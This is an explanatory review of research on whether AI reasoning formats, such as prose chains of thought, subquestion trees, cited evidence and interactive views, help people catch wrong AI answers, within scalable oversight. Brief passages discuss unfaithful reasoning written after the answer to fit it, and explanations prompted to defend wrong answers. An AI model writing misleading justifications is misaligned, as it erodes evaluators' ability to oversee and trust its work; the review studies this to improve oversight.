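# Subquestion trees and prose chains of thought: which format helps evaluators spot wrong AI answers

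## What are the formats, and how can we tell which one works better?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, usually write out some reasoning before they answer. Developers adopted this practice because it makes the models more accurate on problems with several steps, but people now also read the reasoning to decide whether to believe the answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) points out that researchers still mostly judge the reasoning by how it affects the model's performance, and seldom by whether it helps the reader.

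That reader is the evaluator, the person or model that decides whether an AI answer is right. Evaluators often lack the time or knowledge to solve the problem themselves, so their judgment depends a good deal on what the system shows them. This topic is part of scalable oversight, the study of ways to help people judge AI work they could not easily judge alone.

Four formats recur in the research. A prose chain of thought is continuous step-by-step text that ends in an answer. A subquestion tree splits the question into smaller questions, each with its own answer, and any of these may split again; a plain list of subquestions is a tree of depth one. Cited evidence is passages, quotations or links from a source, shown in support of an answer. An interactive view lets the evaluator step through the reasoning or open hidden parts of it. The formats can overlap, since an interactive view may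 contain a prose chain or a tree, and quotations can accompany either.

### One wrong answer in four formats

A school is taking 140 pupils and 14 adults on a trip, in buses that seat 48 and cost £210 each. What will the buses cost? There are 154 people, and 154 / 48 is about 3.2, so the school needs 4 buses and pays £840. Suppose an AI system answers £630. It could have made a local slip, rounding 3.2 down to 3. Or it could have left out the adults, which is a missing subquestion, where every subanswer is right but the subquestions don't cover everything needed.

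| Format | Local slip | Missing subquestion |
|---|---|---|
| Prose chain of thought | "With 140 pupils and 14 adults, 154 people are travelling. Each bus seats 48, and 154 / 48 = 3.2, which gives 3 buses. At £210 each they cost £630." | "There are 140 pupils. Each bus seats 48, and 140 / 48 = 2.9, which gives 3 buses. At £210 each they cost £630." |
| Subquestion tree | How many people are travelling? 154. How many buses do 154 people need? 3. What do 3 buses cost? £630. | How many pupils are travelling? 140. How many buses do 140 pupils need? 3. What do 3 buses cost? £630. |
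| Cited evidence | £630, with the quotations "140 pupils", "14 adults", "seat 48" and "£210 each" | £630, with the quotations "140 pupils", "seat 48" and "£210 each" |
| Interactive view | Three screens: 140 + 14 = 154; 154 / 48 = 3.2, so 3; 3 × £210 = £630 | Three screens: 140 pupils; 140 / 48 = 2.9, so 3; 3 × £210 = £630 |

In the prose chain, the slip is in the middle of a sentence, where it is easy to miss. The tree puts the same slip in a single subanswer, so an evaluator can check "How many buses do 154 people need?" without reading anything else. Checking subanswers one at a time doesn't help when the solution leaves out the adults, because no subanswer in the tree is false, just as no sentence in the prose is. The error is in the list of questions, and an evaluator can find it only by comparing that list with the original problem.

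Cited evidence does little to expose the rounding slip, because all four quotations are accurate and none of them contains the rounding. It does give a clue to the missing adults, because the quotation about them is missing too, but readers can easily overlook that. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) had models colour the facts in a question and the places in the answer that use them. In one wrong answer that people accepted, the model counted two field goals in a football report that described three, and left the third uncoloured. In another, the model coloured the right facts about the funding of a music festival but skipped a subtraction, and gave the shortfall as 330 instead of 246.

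An interactive view shows the rounding on its own screen. Whether it helps with the adults depends on what else stays visible. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the problem in a panel on the left and gave each variable the same colour on both sides of the screen. In such a layout, the 14 could appear on the left with no match on the right.

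People appear to notice the two kinds of fault at different rates. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one chain of thought each, about a moral judgement on a pictured scene, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. About 69% flagged a chain with a contradiction and 66% flagged one with an invented detail, but only 39% flagged one that skipped a critical premise or step. Errors are hard to spot in moral reasoning because the reader can't check it by redoing a calculation.

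Model evaluators show a similar gap. In *MAMath-Bench* (2026), several systems detected wrong and repeated steps in mathematical reasoning very accurately, but even the powerful ones were only moderately good at noticing missing steps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked three sizes of Qwen2.5, an older open-weight model, to repair lists of acceptable answers. The models removed 71 to 86% of the wrong entries the researchers had added, but restored 10 to 38% of the right entries the researchers had deleted.

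This gap does not always appear. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed clinical texts with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as objective errors, a quarter to a third of each. Perhaps omissions are easier to notice for doctors, who have a firm idea of what such a text should contain, than for readers of an unfamiliar argument.

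### Form, content and faithfulness

Two displays can differ in form (the layout and what the evaluator can do with it) or in content (the steps themselves). If an experiment changes both at once, we can't tell which made the difference.

Zhou and colleagues kept the content fixed. A model first encoded each solution as a set of tags for facts, steps, formulas and calculations, and a second pass rendered the same tags as ordinary prose, text to step through, pseudo-code or a graph. But the interactive versions also had coloured variables and a short summary of the problem, which the plain prose lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout. The human test by Nguyen and colleagues is better at isolating a single feature. They removed the colouring from the coloured answers and gave the two versions to different people.

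Other experiments prompt the model for a different kind of reasoning, which changes the content as well as the format. Least-to-Most prompting, for example, has the model list subquestions in one pass and answer them in order in a second, using earlier answers to work out later ones. If Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together, the list begins with "How many apples does Anna have?" The resulting solution differs from a prose chain in length and wording, and it may include steps the prose chain would have left out. Lim and colleagues, who compared six formats produced by different prompts, acknowledge that such differences may explain part of their results. A company choosing how its product should answer gets format and content together anyway, so this kind of comparison is close to its actual decision. But finding out why a format works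 requires holding the content fixed.

Faithfulness is a separate property: the degree to which the displayed reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A model might produce £630 because three buses is a typical answer to this type of problem, and only then write a solution to fit. Experiments have found that written reasoning can leave out what determined the answer. An evaluator who only wants to know whether £630 is right can still use the text, because 3.2 buses must be rounded up to 4 however the model reached its answer.

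*What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) shows that a text can help people spot wrong answers even if it doesn't explain how the model reached them. The researchers gave people a model's answers to factual questions, each with one supporting passage that was not enough to check the answer. Some people also received a second passage with the missing background. The researchers had picked questions on which the model gave the same answer with or without this background, so the second passage did not explain how the model reached its answer. People accepted 47% of the wrong answers with the background and 61% without it. Whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters more to someone who wants to predict how the model will behave on the next problem.

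### What to measure

Three measures concern the reasoning. Detection means saying correctly that a piece of reasoning contains an error, and localization means naming the step that contains it. A false alarm is a report of an error in reasoning that has none. Two more concern the answer. Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Discrimination is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted:

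discrimination = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

It is 1 for a perfect evaluator, and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth.

The two groups of measures usually move together, but they can diverge when faulty reasoning leads to a right answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) damages a mathematical solution but leaves its final answer correct, so a model that rejects the solution must have assessed the reasoning rather than just recognised the answer.

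Many studies report none of these and give only accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. Accuracy depends heavily on the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose nine out of ten answers are wrong. An evaluator who says "wrong" every time has an accuracy of 90% but a discrimination of 0, because they accept none of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A second evaluator who accepts the one right answer and rejects seven of the nine wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a discrimination of 1 − 2/9, or 0.78. The first evaluator has the higher accuracy, even though the second is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

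The example is close to a real experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which each participant judged nine wrong solutions and one right one. Accuracy was 73.5% with plain prose and 85.6% with the graph, but marking every solution incorrect would have scored 90%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set would have needed eighteen problems, too many to hold people's attention. Participants were clearly finding errors, though, because they named the faulty step 66% of the time with prose and 85% with the graph. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a blind guess would have been right at most a quarter of the time. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the graph also increased false alarms, since each person saw only one right solution, which comes to about thirty such judgements per format.

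When most answers are right, accuracy also rises little even if people get better at rejecting wrong ones. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, 70% of the answers were right, so a person who agreed with everything would have scored 70%. The background passage cut overreliance by 14 points and left acceptance of right answers at 88 or 89%, so discrimination rose from 0.28 to 0.41. But accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which was not statistically significant.

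The base rate can even reverse the ranking of two formats. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw coloured answers accepted 84.5% of the right ones and rejected 54.8% of the wrong ones. People who saw the same answers without colour accepted 78.8% and rejected 72.2%. If r is the share of answers that are right, accuracy is r times the first figure plus (1 − r) times the second:

| Share of answers that are right | Accuracy, plain text | Accuracy, coloured text |
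|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 57.8% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% |
| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues used this formula to estimate that colouring would help on most real datasets, where models are usually right. The arithmetic is correct, but the gain comes from people accepting more answers, both right and wrong. Discrimination is 0.51 for plain text and 0.39 for coloured text, whatever share of the answers is right, so the colouring made people worse at catching the occasional wrong answer.

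Discrimination also has a limit, because it gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, and these mistakes are seldom equally harmful. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents an interactive view for diagnosing long chains of thought, argues for tolerating false alarms, because a missed error sends the user back to search the whole chain, while a false alarm adds one item to a short list of suspects. That holds when the reader already suspects an error, but it is less convincing for routine checking. Park and colleagues found that people flagged 15.5% of clean chains. If 50 of 1,000 answers rested on contradictory reasoning, readers flagging at the rates in that study would flag about 35 of the 50 faulty chains and about 147 of the 950 sound ones, so about four in five flags would be false. It seems best to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong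 answers separately, and let the people affected by the errors weigh them.

### Injected errors and natural ones

Scoring localization requires knowing where the error is, so researchers often insert a mistake into a correct solution. They can put the same mistake into a prose chain, a tree and a graph, so that no format gets easier errors than another, and use the original solution to measure false alarms. Inserting errors had a further benefit in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, for which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. People who later rated critiques of the code agreed with one another more when they had these descriptions. Studies that use models' own wrong answers, such as those by Goyal and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, can measure whether evaluators accept or reject an answer, but they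 can't score localization because the wrong step isn't marked.

An injected error may not resemble the mistakes a model makes by itself. Suppose a researcher changes "4 buses" to "3 buses" in the second step of the correct solution but leaves the last step at 4 × £210 = £840. An evaluator can spot the mismatch between the two lines without doing the division. A model that rounded down would most likely have used 3 in every later line and arrived at £630. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* includes edits of both types. One deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the answer back on a new line, which leaves a visible gap. Another replaces the correct final value with the same wrong number wherever it occurs, so the reasoning still matches the answer.

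Small language models trained to recognise injected errors can still miss most natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise injected errors in multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles, then tested them on errors that arose naturally in models trained on clean solutions. One model recognised 94% of the injected Sudoku errors but only 8% of the natural ones, and another fell from 83% to 20% on multiplication. The drop on multiplication occurred even though the injector could reproduce more than 95% of the natural errors digit for digit. The researchers attribute such drops to natural errors depending on the context in which the model makes them. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were continuing a half-finished solution, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about human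 readers. But the experiment shows that injected errors can closely match natural ones and still be a poor test of whether natural errors get caught.

Collections of natural errors are biased too, because they leave out the errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones a better format would need to expose. McAleese and colleagues also used bugs that ChatGPT had produced unprompted and that a human rater had pointed out. These were typically easier for people to spot than the inserted bugs, as expected, since a person had already caught each one.

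The type of error injected also matters. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common type of error in the unedited reasoning of six models that work with images and text. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps among the nine error types in their experiment. Lim and colleagues injected only wrong calculations and wrong premises, and "missing reasoning step" was just a decoy answer offered to participants. Good results for a format in that test therefore show that it helps evaluators catch errors like the rounded-down bus, but not whether it helps them notice omissions like the 14 adults.

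## How well can people find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution?

The baseline for any new format is ordinary step-by-step text. Most of what researchers know about how people check such text comes from mathematics, where a step is usually either right or wrong and someone can determine which. People with mathematical training mostly agree on whether a solution contains an error, but much less on where it is. First-year students do far worse, and in one experiment they accepted clearly flawed proofs about half the time.

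### Why the first error is the target

In the bus problem, rounding 3.2 buses down to 3 leads to a price of 3 × £210 = £630. The multiplication is correct and follows from the previous step, but the price is wrong, so one annotator could reasonably mark the step right and another could mark it wrong. Because of this ambiguity, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked only for the earliest error in each solution in *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions with expert labels.

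Stopping at the first error also saves work. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that, without a final answer to check against, judging whether a solution is correct means looking for its first mistake, so recording where it occurs takes little extra work. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead had people label every step and count anything derived from an earlier mistake as wrong, as a strict competition marker would. By that rule, 780 of their 1,860 steps are wrong, but this count includes both new mistakes and steps that follow from earlier ones.

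Researchers also differ over what counts as an error. Suppose a solution gives 154 / 48 as 3.3, still rounds up to 4 buses, and then charges £240 a bus instead of £210. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of AI solutions to physics problems, defines the first error as the first false claim, whether or not it affects the answer, which here is the division. *FaithSieve* (2026), which checks proofs with the help of formal verification, defines it as the earliest step that makes a proof mathematically unreliable, which here is more naturally the price. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts record the first fatal error, which stops a proof from establishing its conclusion, and any earlier recoverable errors, which a minor correction would fix.

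Omissions are harder to locate because no line contains the missing step. If the solution forgets the 14 adults, its opening statement that there are 140 pupils is true, and its first false claim is the later one that the school needs 3 buses. But *AutoPRM* (2024) uses a rule from earlier work on school mathematics that also counts a step as an error if the correct solution can't be reached without revising that step. An annotator following that rule might mark the earlier step that sets up the calculation with pupils alone.

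### How people label steps

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, showed labellers solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written one step to a line. The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. "Neutral" covered steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. The researchers mostly picked solutions with wrong final answers that their best automatic checker had rated highly, so the errors were probably less obvious than average. Before starting, each labeller had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

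Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts, and added a fourth and fifth if those three disagreed. They kept a solution once three experts agreed on the first wrong step or agreed that there was no error. They discarded the solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed, which were about 30% of the total.

Much simpler material gives almost perfect agreement. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had people without special expertise check reasoning about puzzles such as sorting words or following objects as they change places. In one of their examples the model drops the word "hypochlorite" from its list in the fourth step, then puts it back in the fifth and gives the right answer. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than by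 chance, was between 0.979 and 0.998. (The language models of 2023 did poorly on the same task, though *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that newer reasoning models do better.)

At the other extreme, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses AI proofs of research-level results from a project called First Proof. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. Of the 16 proofs, 13 have flaws, and merging duplicate reports left 24 separate errors.

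| Source | What people checked | Who checked it | Agreement or quality control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | About 75,000 solutions to competition problems, with 800,000 step labels | Hired labellers | Entry test, then hidden test questions |
| Tyen and colleagues | 1,200 puzzle solutions (a program labelled most of another 986) | At least three non-experts each | Alpha of 0.979 or higher |
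| Zheng and colleagues | 3,400 solutions, from school to olympiad level | Three to five people with doctoral-level mathematics each | About 30% discarded |
| Pandit and colleagues | 200 solutions to 80 olympiad-level problems | Mostly people with graduate training in mathematics | Three rounds of review |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, pilot | 18 physics solutions | Six annotators | Pairs named the same step 43% of the time |
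| *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* | 16 research-level proofs | Two or three mathematicians each | Researchers merged the referees' reports |

Annotators in the larger mathematical projects had help that an ordinary evaluator lacks. Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the correct final answer but withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing them towards one method. Zheng and colleagues found that even experts with doctoral-level mathematics hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, which made their work slower and less reliable, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Pandit and colleagues also supplied official solutions. These figures are better read as a best case, because an evaluator who already had the correct answer would seldom need to inspect the AI's reasoning.

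### Harder problems and longer solutions

Zheng and colleagues drew problems from four collections of increasing difficulty. For the solutions they eventually kept, they recorded how often the first three experts gave the same label.

| Problems | Average steps in faulty solutions | First three agreed, faulty solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions | Right answers reached through faulty reasoning |
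|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary school) | 5.3 | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 6.8 | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 8.6 | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Experts find it easier to agree that a solution has no errors than to agree on where a faulty one first goes wrong. This is partly because there is only one "no error" label, but an error could be placed at any of several steps. The table overstates their agreement because it leaves out the discarded solutions. If those count as disagreements, the first three experts gave the same label for only about 46% of all the solutions they looked at.

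The last column shows that, on the hardest problems, about half of the solutions with a right final answer contained an error in an earlier step. The models that wrote these solutions are old, so the rate is probably different for current ones, but a right answer to a hard problem is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

Length can make localization harder even if no single step is difficult. Say an evaluator wrongly flags 3% of sound steps and correctly flags 90% of faulty ones. To name an error at step k, they have to pass k − 1 sound steps and then flag the faulty one. If the steps are independent, the probability is

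P(right step) = 0.97^(k − 1) × 0.9

The chance of finding the first wrong step is 85% when it is step 3 and 64% when it is step 12. The drop comes entirely from false alarms on earlier steps, so it almost disappears if sound steps are easy to recognise. The results of Tyen and colleagues fit this, because their word-sorting solutions averaged nearly 12 steps and annotators still agreed almost perfectly. Difficulty also seems to matter more than length in the expert data, where faulty solutions from OlympiadBench were slightly longer than those from Omni-MATH, yet experts agreed on them more often.

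Checking hard proofs is slow. Pandit and colleagues report more than 500 hours of work on 200 solutions, including reviews, or about two and a half hours each. Few evaluators have that much time.

### What agreement between annotators can show

Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate they can be on average. In the pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. If each solution has one right label, at least one annotator is wrong whenever two disagree. Pairs disagreed on the step 57% of the time, so annotators must have been wrong about it at least 28% of the time on average.

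Some of that disagreement may be about where one step ends and the next begins. Agreement rose to 64% when the researchers counted labels one step apart as matching. If one evaluator marks the line that introduces a bad assumption and another marks the line that uses it, they have probably noticed the same problem. Zheng and colleagues had a related difficulty because some models broke their solutions into many tiny fragments and others into long paragraphs, so they had a language model redraw the breaks before any expert saw the text. Exact localization scores therefore depend partly on how the solution is divided into steps.

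High agreement among experts doesn't guarantee accuracy, because several people can overlook the same error. Zheng and colleagues could identify such cases when the final answer was wrong but the experts had agreed that every step was right. These were fewer than 1% of solutions, mostly at olympiad level. But the experts had the reference answer, so they could tell when a solution must contain an error. When the final answer is right, they have no such warning and there is no outside check on their labels, so it is unknown how often they all miss an error in those solutions.

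Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the cases that people find hardest, as does leaving out errors that nobody noticed.

### How students and mathematicians check proofs

Studies in mathematics education come closer to the evaluator's situation, because participants judge an argument without being told whether it is correct. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight American undergraduates taking an introductory course on proof. Each read four short arguments, written by earlier students, for the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3 then n is divisible by 3. Only one of the arguments was a proof.

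On first reading, the students gave the correct verdict in 15 of 32 cases. They accepted the real proof five times out of eight and the flawed arguments eight times out of 24. Discrimination, the difference between those two rates, was 0.29 if "unsure" counts as not accepting. The interviewer, who was also their course instructor, asked and answered questions without revealing which argument was the proof. By the end of a second reading of the same text, the students had 26 of 32 verdicts right, and discrimination had risen to 0.75. With eight students the exact figures mean little, but the improvement points to a risk for experiments on formats. If a display merely makes people look again, experimenters could mistakenly attribute the benefit to its layout.

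*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) used the same four arguments and two others, with no interviewer in the room. Eighteen first-year undergraduates and twelve research mathematicians at Loughborough University read them on a screen that recorded their eye movements, and took as long as they liked. The mathematicians always rejected the three arguments that had clear mistakes, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 cases (52%). Only 11 of the 18 students (61%) accepted the real proof, so their discrimination, the difference between these two acceptance rates, was about 0.09.

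The mathematicians did not take significantly longer overall, but they spent less of their reading time on formulae (45%, compared with 55% for students). They moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for students, and most of the extra movements went back and forth between neighbouring lines.

Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another. They tested this on the longest argument by comparing places where a new line needed a warrant with places where it didn't, such as where the line only gave a definition. Mathematicians made 14.9 more back-and-forth eye movements where a warrant was needed, and students made 5.0 more. This suggests that much of the experts' checking concerned the gaps between statements, where an unjustified leap would occur, although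 eye movements can't show what somebody is thinking.

Mathematicians don't always agree on whether a proof is valid. The twelve at Loughborough split seven to five on the argument that Selden and Selden considered a real proof, and six to six on a calculus argument that relied on unstated properties of the number e. Some objected to the style, others to the hidden assumptions. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians about one purported calculus proof. They also disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more willing to accept it than pure mathematicians. This looks more like a difference in standards than a failure to notice something. *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs* found that professors gave the same proofs quite different scores, partly because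 they judged the seriousness of errors differently.

However, *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof* reports a strong consensus on typical proofs that use standard methods. All twelve mathematicians at Loughborough also rejected all three arguments with clear mistakes, so their disagreements over the other arguments don't show that experts are poor at finding definite errors.

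### Which errors people miss most

The large labelled sets are little help here. Zheng and colleagues told annotators to look for calculation errors, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications, but did not ask them to record which kind they found, because the categories were too hard to separate. The arguments used by Inglis and Alcock allow a rough comparison.

| Fault in the argument | Students who accepted it (of 18) | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) |
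|---|---|---|
| Proves the converse: assumes that n is a multiple of 3 and shows that n² is | 11 | 0 |
| Bad algebra and a false conclusion: writes 3n(n + 2) for 3n(3n + 2), then says that a multiple of 3 plus 1 is divisible by 3 | 9 | 0 |
| False premise: says that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same (9 is a counterexample) | 8 | 0 |
| Unjustified leap: goes straight from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" | 4 | 5 |

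There is only one argument of each kind, and they differ in length and subject, so the gaps between 11, 9 and 8 students may mean nothing. The converse error also misled the students Selden and Selden interviewed. On first reading, four of the eight accepted the argument that contained it and only two rejected it. One student liked the argument and found it clearer than the others. Only two students ever said that it proved the converse, the same two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview. Each line after the first looks reasonable, and a reader has to compare the whole argument with the theorem to see that it runs in the wrong direction. The missing adults in the bus problem are hard to spot for much the same reason.

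Students noticed slips in algebra and notation more readily, but still sometimes reached the wrong verdict. Five of the eight commented on notational errors in the argument with bad algebra, yet three still accepted it. One of them spent 15 minutes on the argument and concluded that it was a proof apart from a small mistake in notation. An evaluator has to notice a slip and then decide whether it damages the conclusion, and a test that scores only localization doesn't measure that decision.

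Students were somewhat more likely than mathematicians to reject the unjustified leap, the reverse of the usual order, though the difference was not statistically significant. The leap's conclusion is correct, because 3 is prime and can't divide n × n without dividing n. A mathematician can supply that reason at once, and may not mind that the argument omits it. Experts checking AI reasoning may likewise fill a gap without noticing and credit the system with a step it never took. Readers without that knowledge may be more suspicious of the gap but less able to tell whether it can be filled.

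The best evidence on plain arithmetic slips comes from the study by Tyen and colleagues, in which annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly about multi-step sums. In the study by Park and colleagues, readers noticed few of the skipped steps. People therefore seem to be best at finding a false calculation within a line, and worse when each line looks acceptable and the fault lies in what is missing or in what the lines prove together.

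### Errors in solutions written by AI

People might check AI solutions less carefully than student proofs, because AI solutions are usually fluent and student proofs are often clumsy. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice physics questions, each with an answer and a short explanation by GPT-5.1. Two of the answers were wrong. The students accepted the wrong answers 7.9% of the time and rejected the right ones 21.1% of the time, a discrimination of 0.71, which is much better than the Loughborough students did with proofs. However, the questions tested basic concepts that many of the engineering students had studied, and the students could often have worked out the answers without relying on the explanations.

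Deutsch and Oca only asked students whether each solution was correct, so their study doesn't measure how well people find the wrong step. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, readers of plain prose found it 66% of the time. Deutsch and Oca also found that students who used AI tools more often tended to make fewer correct judgements (a rank correlation of −0.36), although four questions are too few to measure anyone's ability well. Before showing the students any solutions, they asked them how confident they were that they could detect AI hallucinations. That probably put the students on their guard, and may be one reason they rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones.

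## Does reading an AI's prose reasoning help people reject wrong answers?

Deutsch and Oca's students always saw an explanation, so their results can't show whether it helped more than seeing the answer alone. In the most direct experiment to compare the two, people who read the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but just as many wrong ones. That experiment was small, and others suggest that the effect depends on how much the reader already knows.

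### One experiment, five displays

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a very hard Indian entrance exam for engineering. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, by DeepSeek R1, a model that exposes its full reasoning. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

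The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer, and a second also saw R1's full prose chain of thought (its "trace"). A third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by another model. The last two groups saw explanations that a model wrote afterwards, without using R1's reasoning. For the one-sided explanation, the researchers told the model to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. For the two-sided explanation, they asked for reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect.

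| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.34 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.35 |

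The last two columns are calculated from the published acceptance rates, and the intervals treat every judgement as independent. (The percentages imply 24 people, not 25, in the first and last groups.)

The full trace and the summary can differ greatly in how much work they show. In one problem, R1 correctly evaluates an integral as π²/4 − 2. In the full trace, it simplifies the integral with a symmetry argument, rechecks the argument, and then works out the result line by line. The summary keeps the symmetry argument but replaces the remaining work with "After performing the necessary calculations". If R1 had made a mistake in that work, a reader of the summary could not have found it.

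The two-sided explanation gives a sound derivation and then lists things that could go wrong, such as a sign error near the end that would give π²/4 + 2, another of the options. But the explanation doesn't show that R1 made this error, and R1 didn't. The reader still has to decide whether the objections apply to the solution or are just mistakes that somebody could make.

### Do traces persuade without informing?

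In Palod and colleagues' study, the full trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as the two-sided explanation did, although the paper concludes that only the two-sided explanation helps and that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". If the trace were only persuasive, people would have accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Compared with the answer alone, it raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. The two-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7. Discrimination was 21.0 points for the trace and 20.8 for the two-sided explanation.

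The one-sided explanation fits the researchers' description better because it raised acceptance of both right answers (by 14 points) and wrong answers (by 4 points). Even so, people who read it were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw no explanation.

Two other statements in the paper conflict with its figures. Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest with no explanation (47.3%), followed by the one-sided explanation (43.9%), the summary (43.6%), the trace (41.9%) and the two-sided explanation (40.9%). They also write that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but the summary did so too, by 6 and 3 points.

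Participants' ratings of the traces provide better evidence for the persuasion theory. After each verdict, participants reported whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages imply that when they found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. These figures don't prove that people accepted answers because they felt they understood the traces. They gave the rating after the verdict, and may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe it.

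Readers of the trace and readers of the two-sided explanation were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided explanation looks preferable if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, since its readers accepted 47% of wrong answers, compared with 54% for readers of the trace. However, they also rejected more right answers (32% compared with 25%). With groups this small, a difference of 7 points could easily be chance.

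The experiment is too small to settle most of these comparisons. The trace group's advantage in discrimination over the answer-only group is 0.15, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.34, which includes zero. A regression by Palod and colleagues found that people judged answers significantly more accurately with the two-sided explanation than with none (p = 0.032), but a simpler interval for the same difference, also in their appendix, runs from −2.6 to 17.0 points and so includes zero. The regression found practically no difference in accuracy between the trace and the two-sided explanation (p = 0.933), but the sample could have missed a sizeable one.

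Researchers would need about 80 people per group, each judging eight answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain in discrimination from 0.06 to 0.21. They would need about 190 per group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47%. The data therefore do not justify choosing the two-sided explanation over the trace, but they give no reason to think that traces made people worse at judging answers.

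### When readers can work on the problem themselves

Palod and colleagues also asked people before each problem whether they could solve it. When people said they couldn't, 47% of their verdicts were correct with the answer alone and 59% with the trace. When they said they knew the answer immediately, 80% were correct with the answer alone and 64% with the trace. Few responses fell into the second category, so those last two percentages are rough. Still, the results suggest that a trace is most useful to people who can't solve the problem themselves, and may distract people who could have judged the answer without it.

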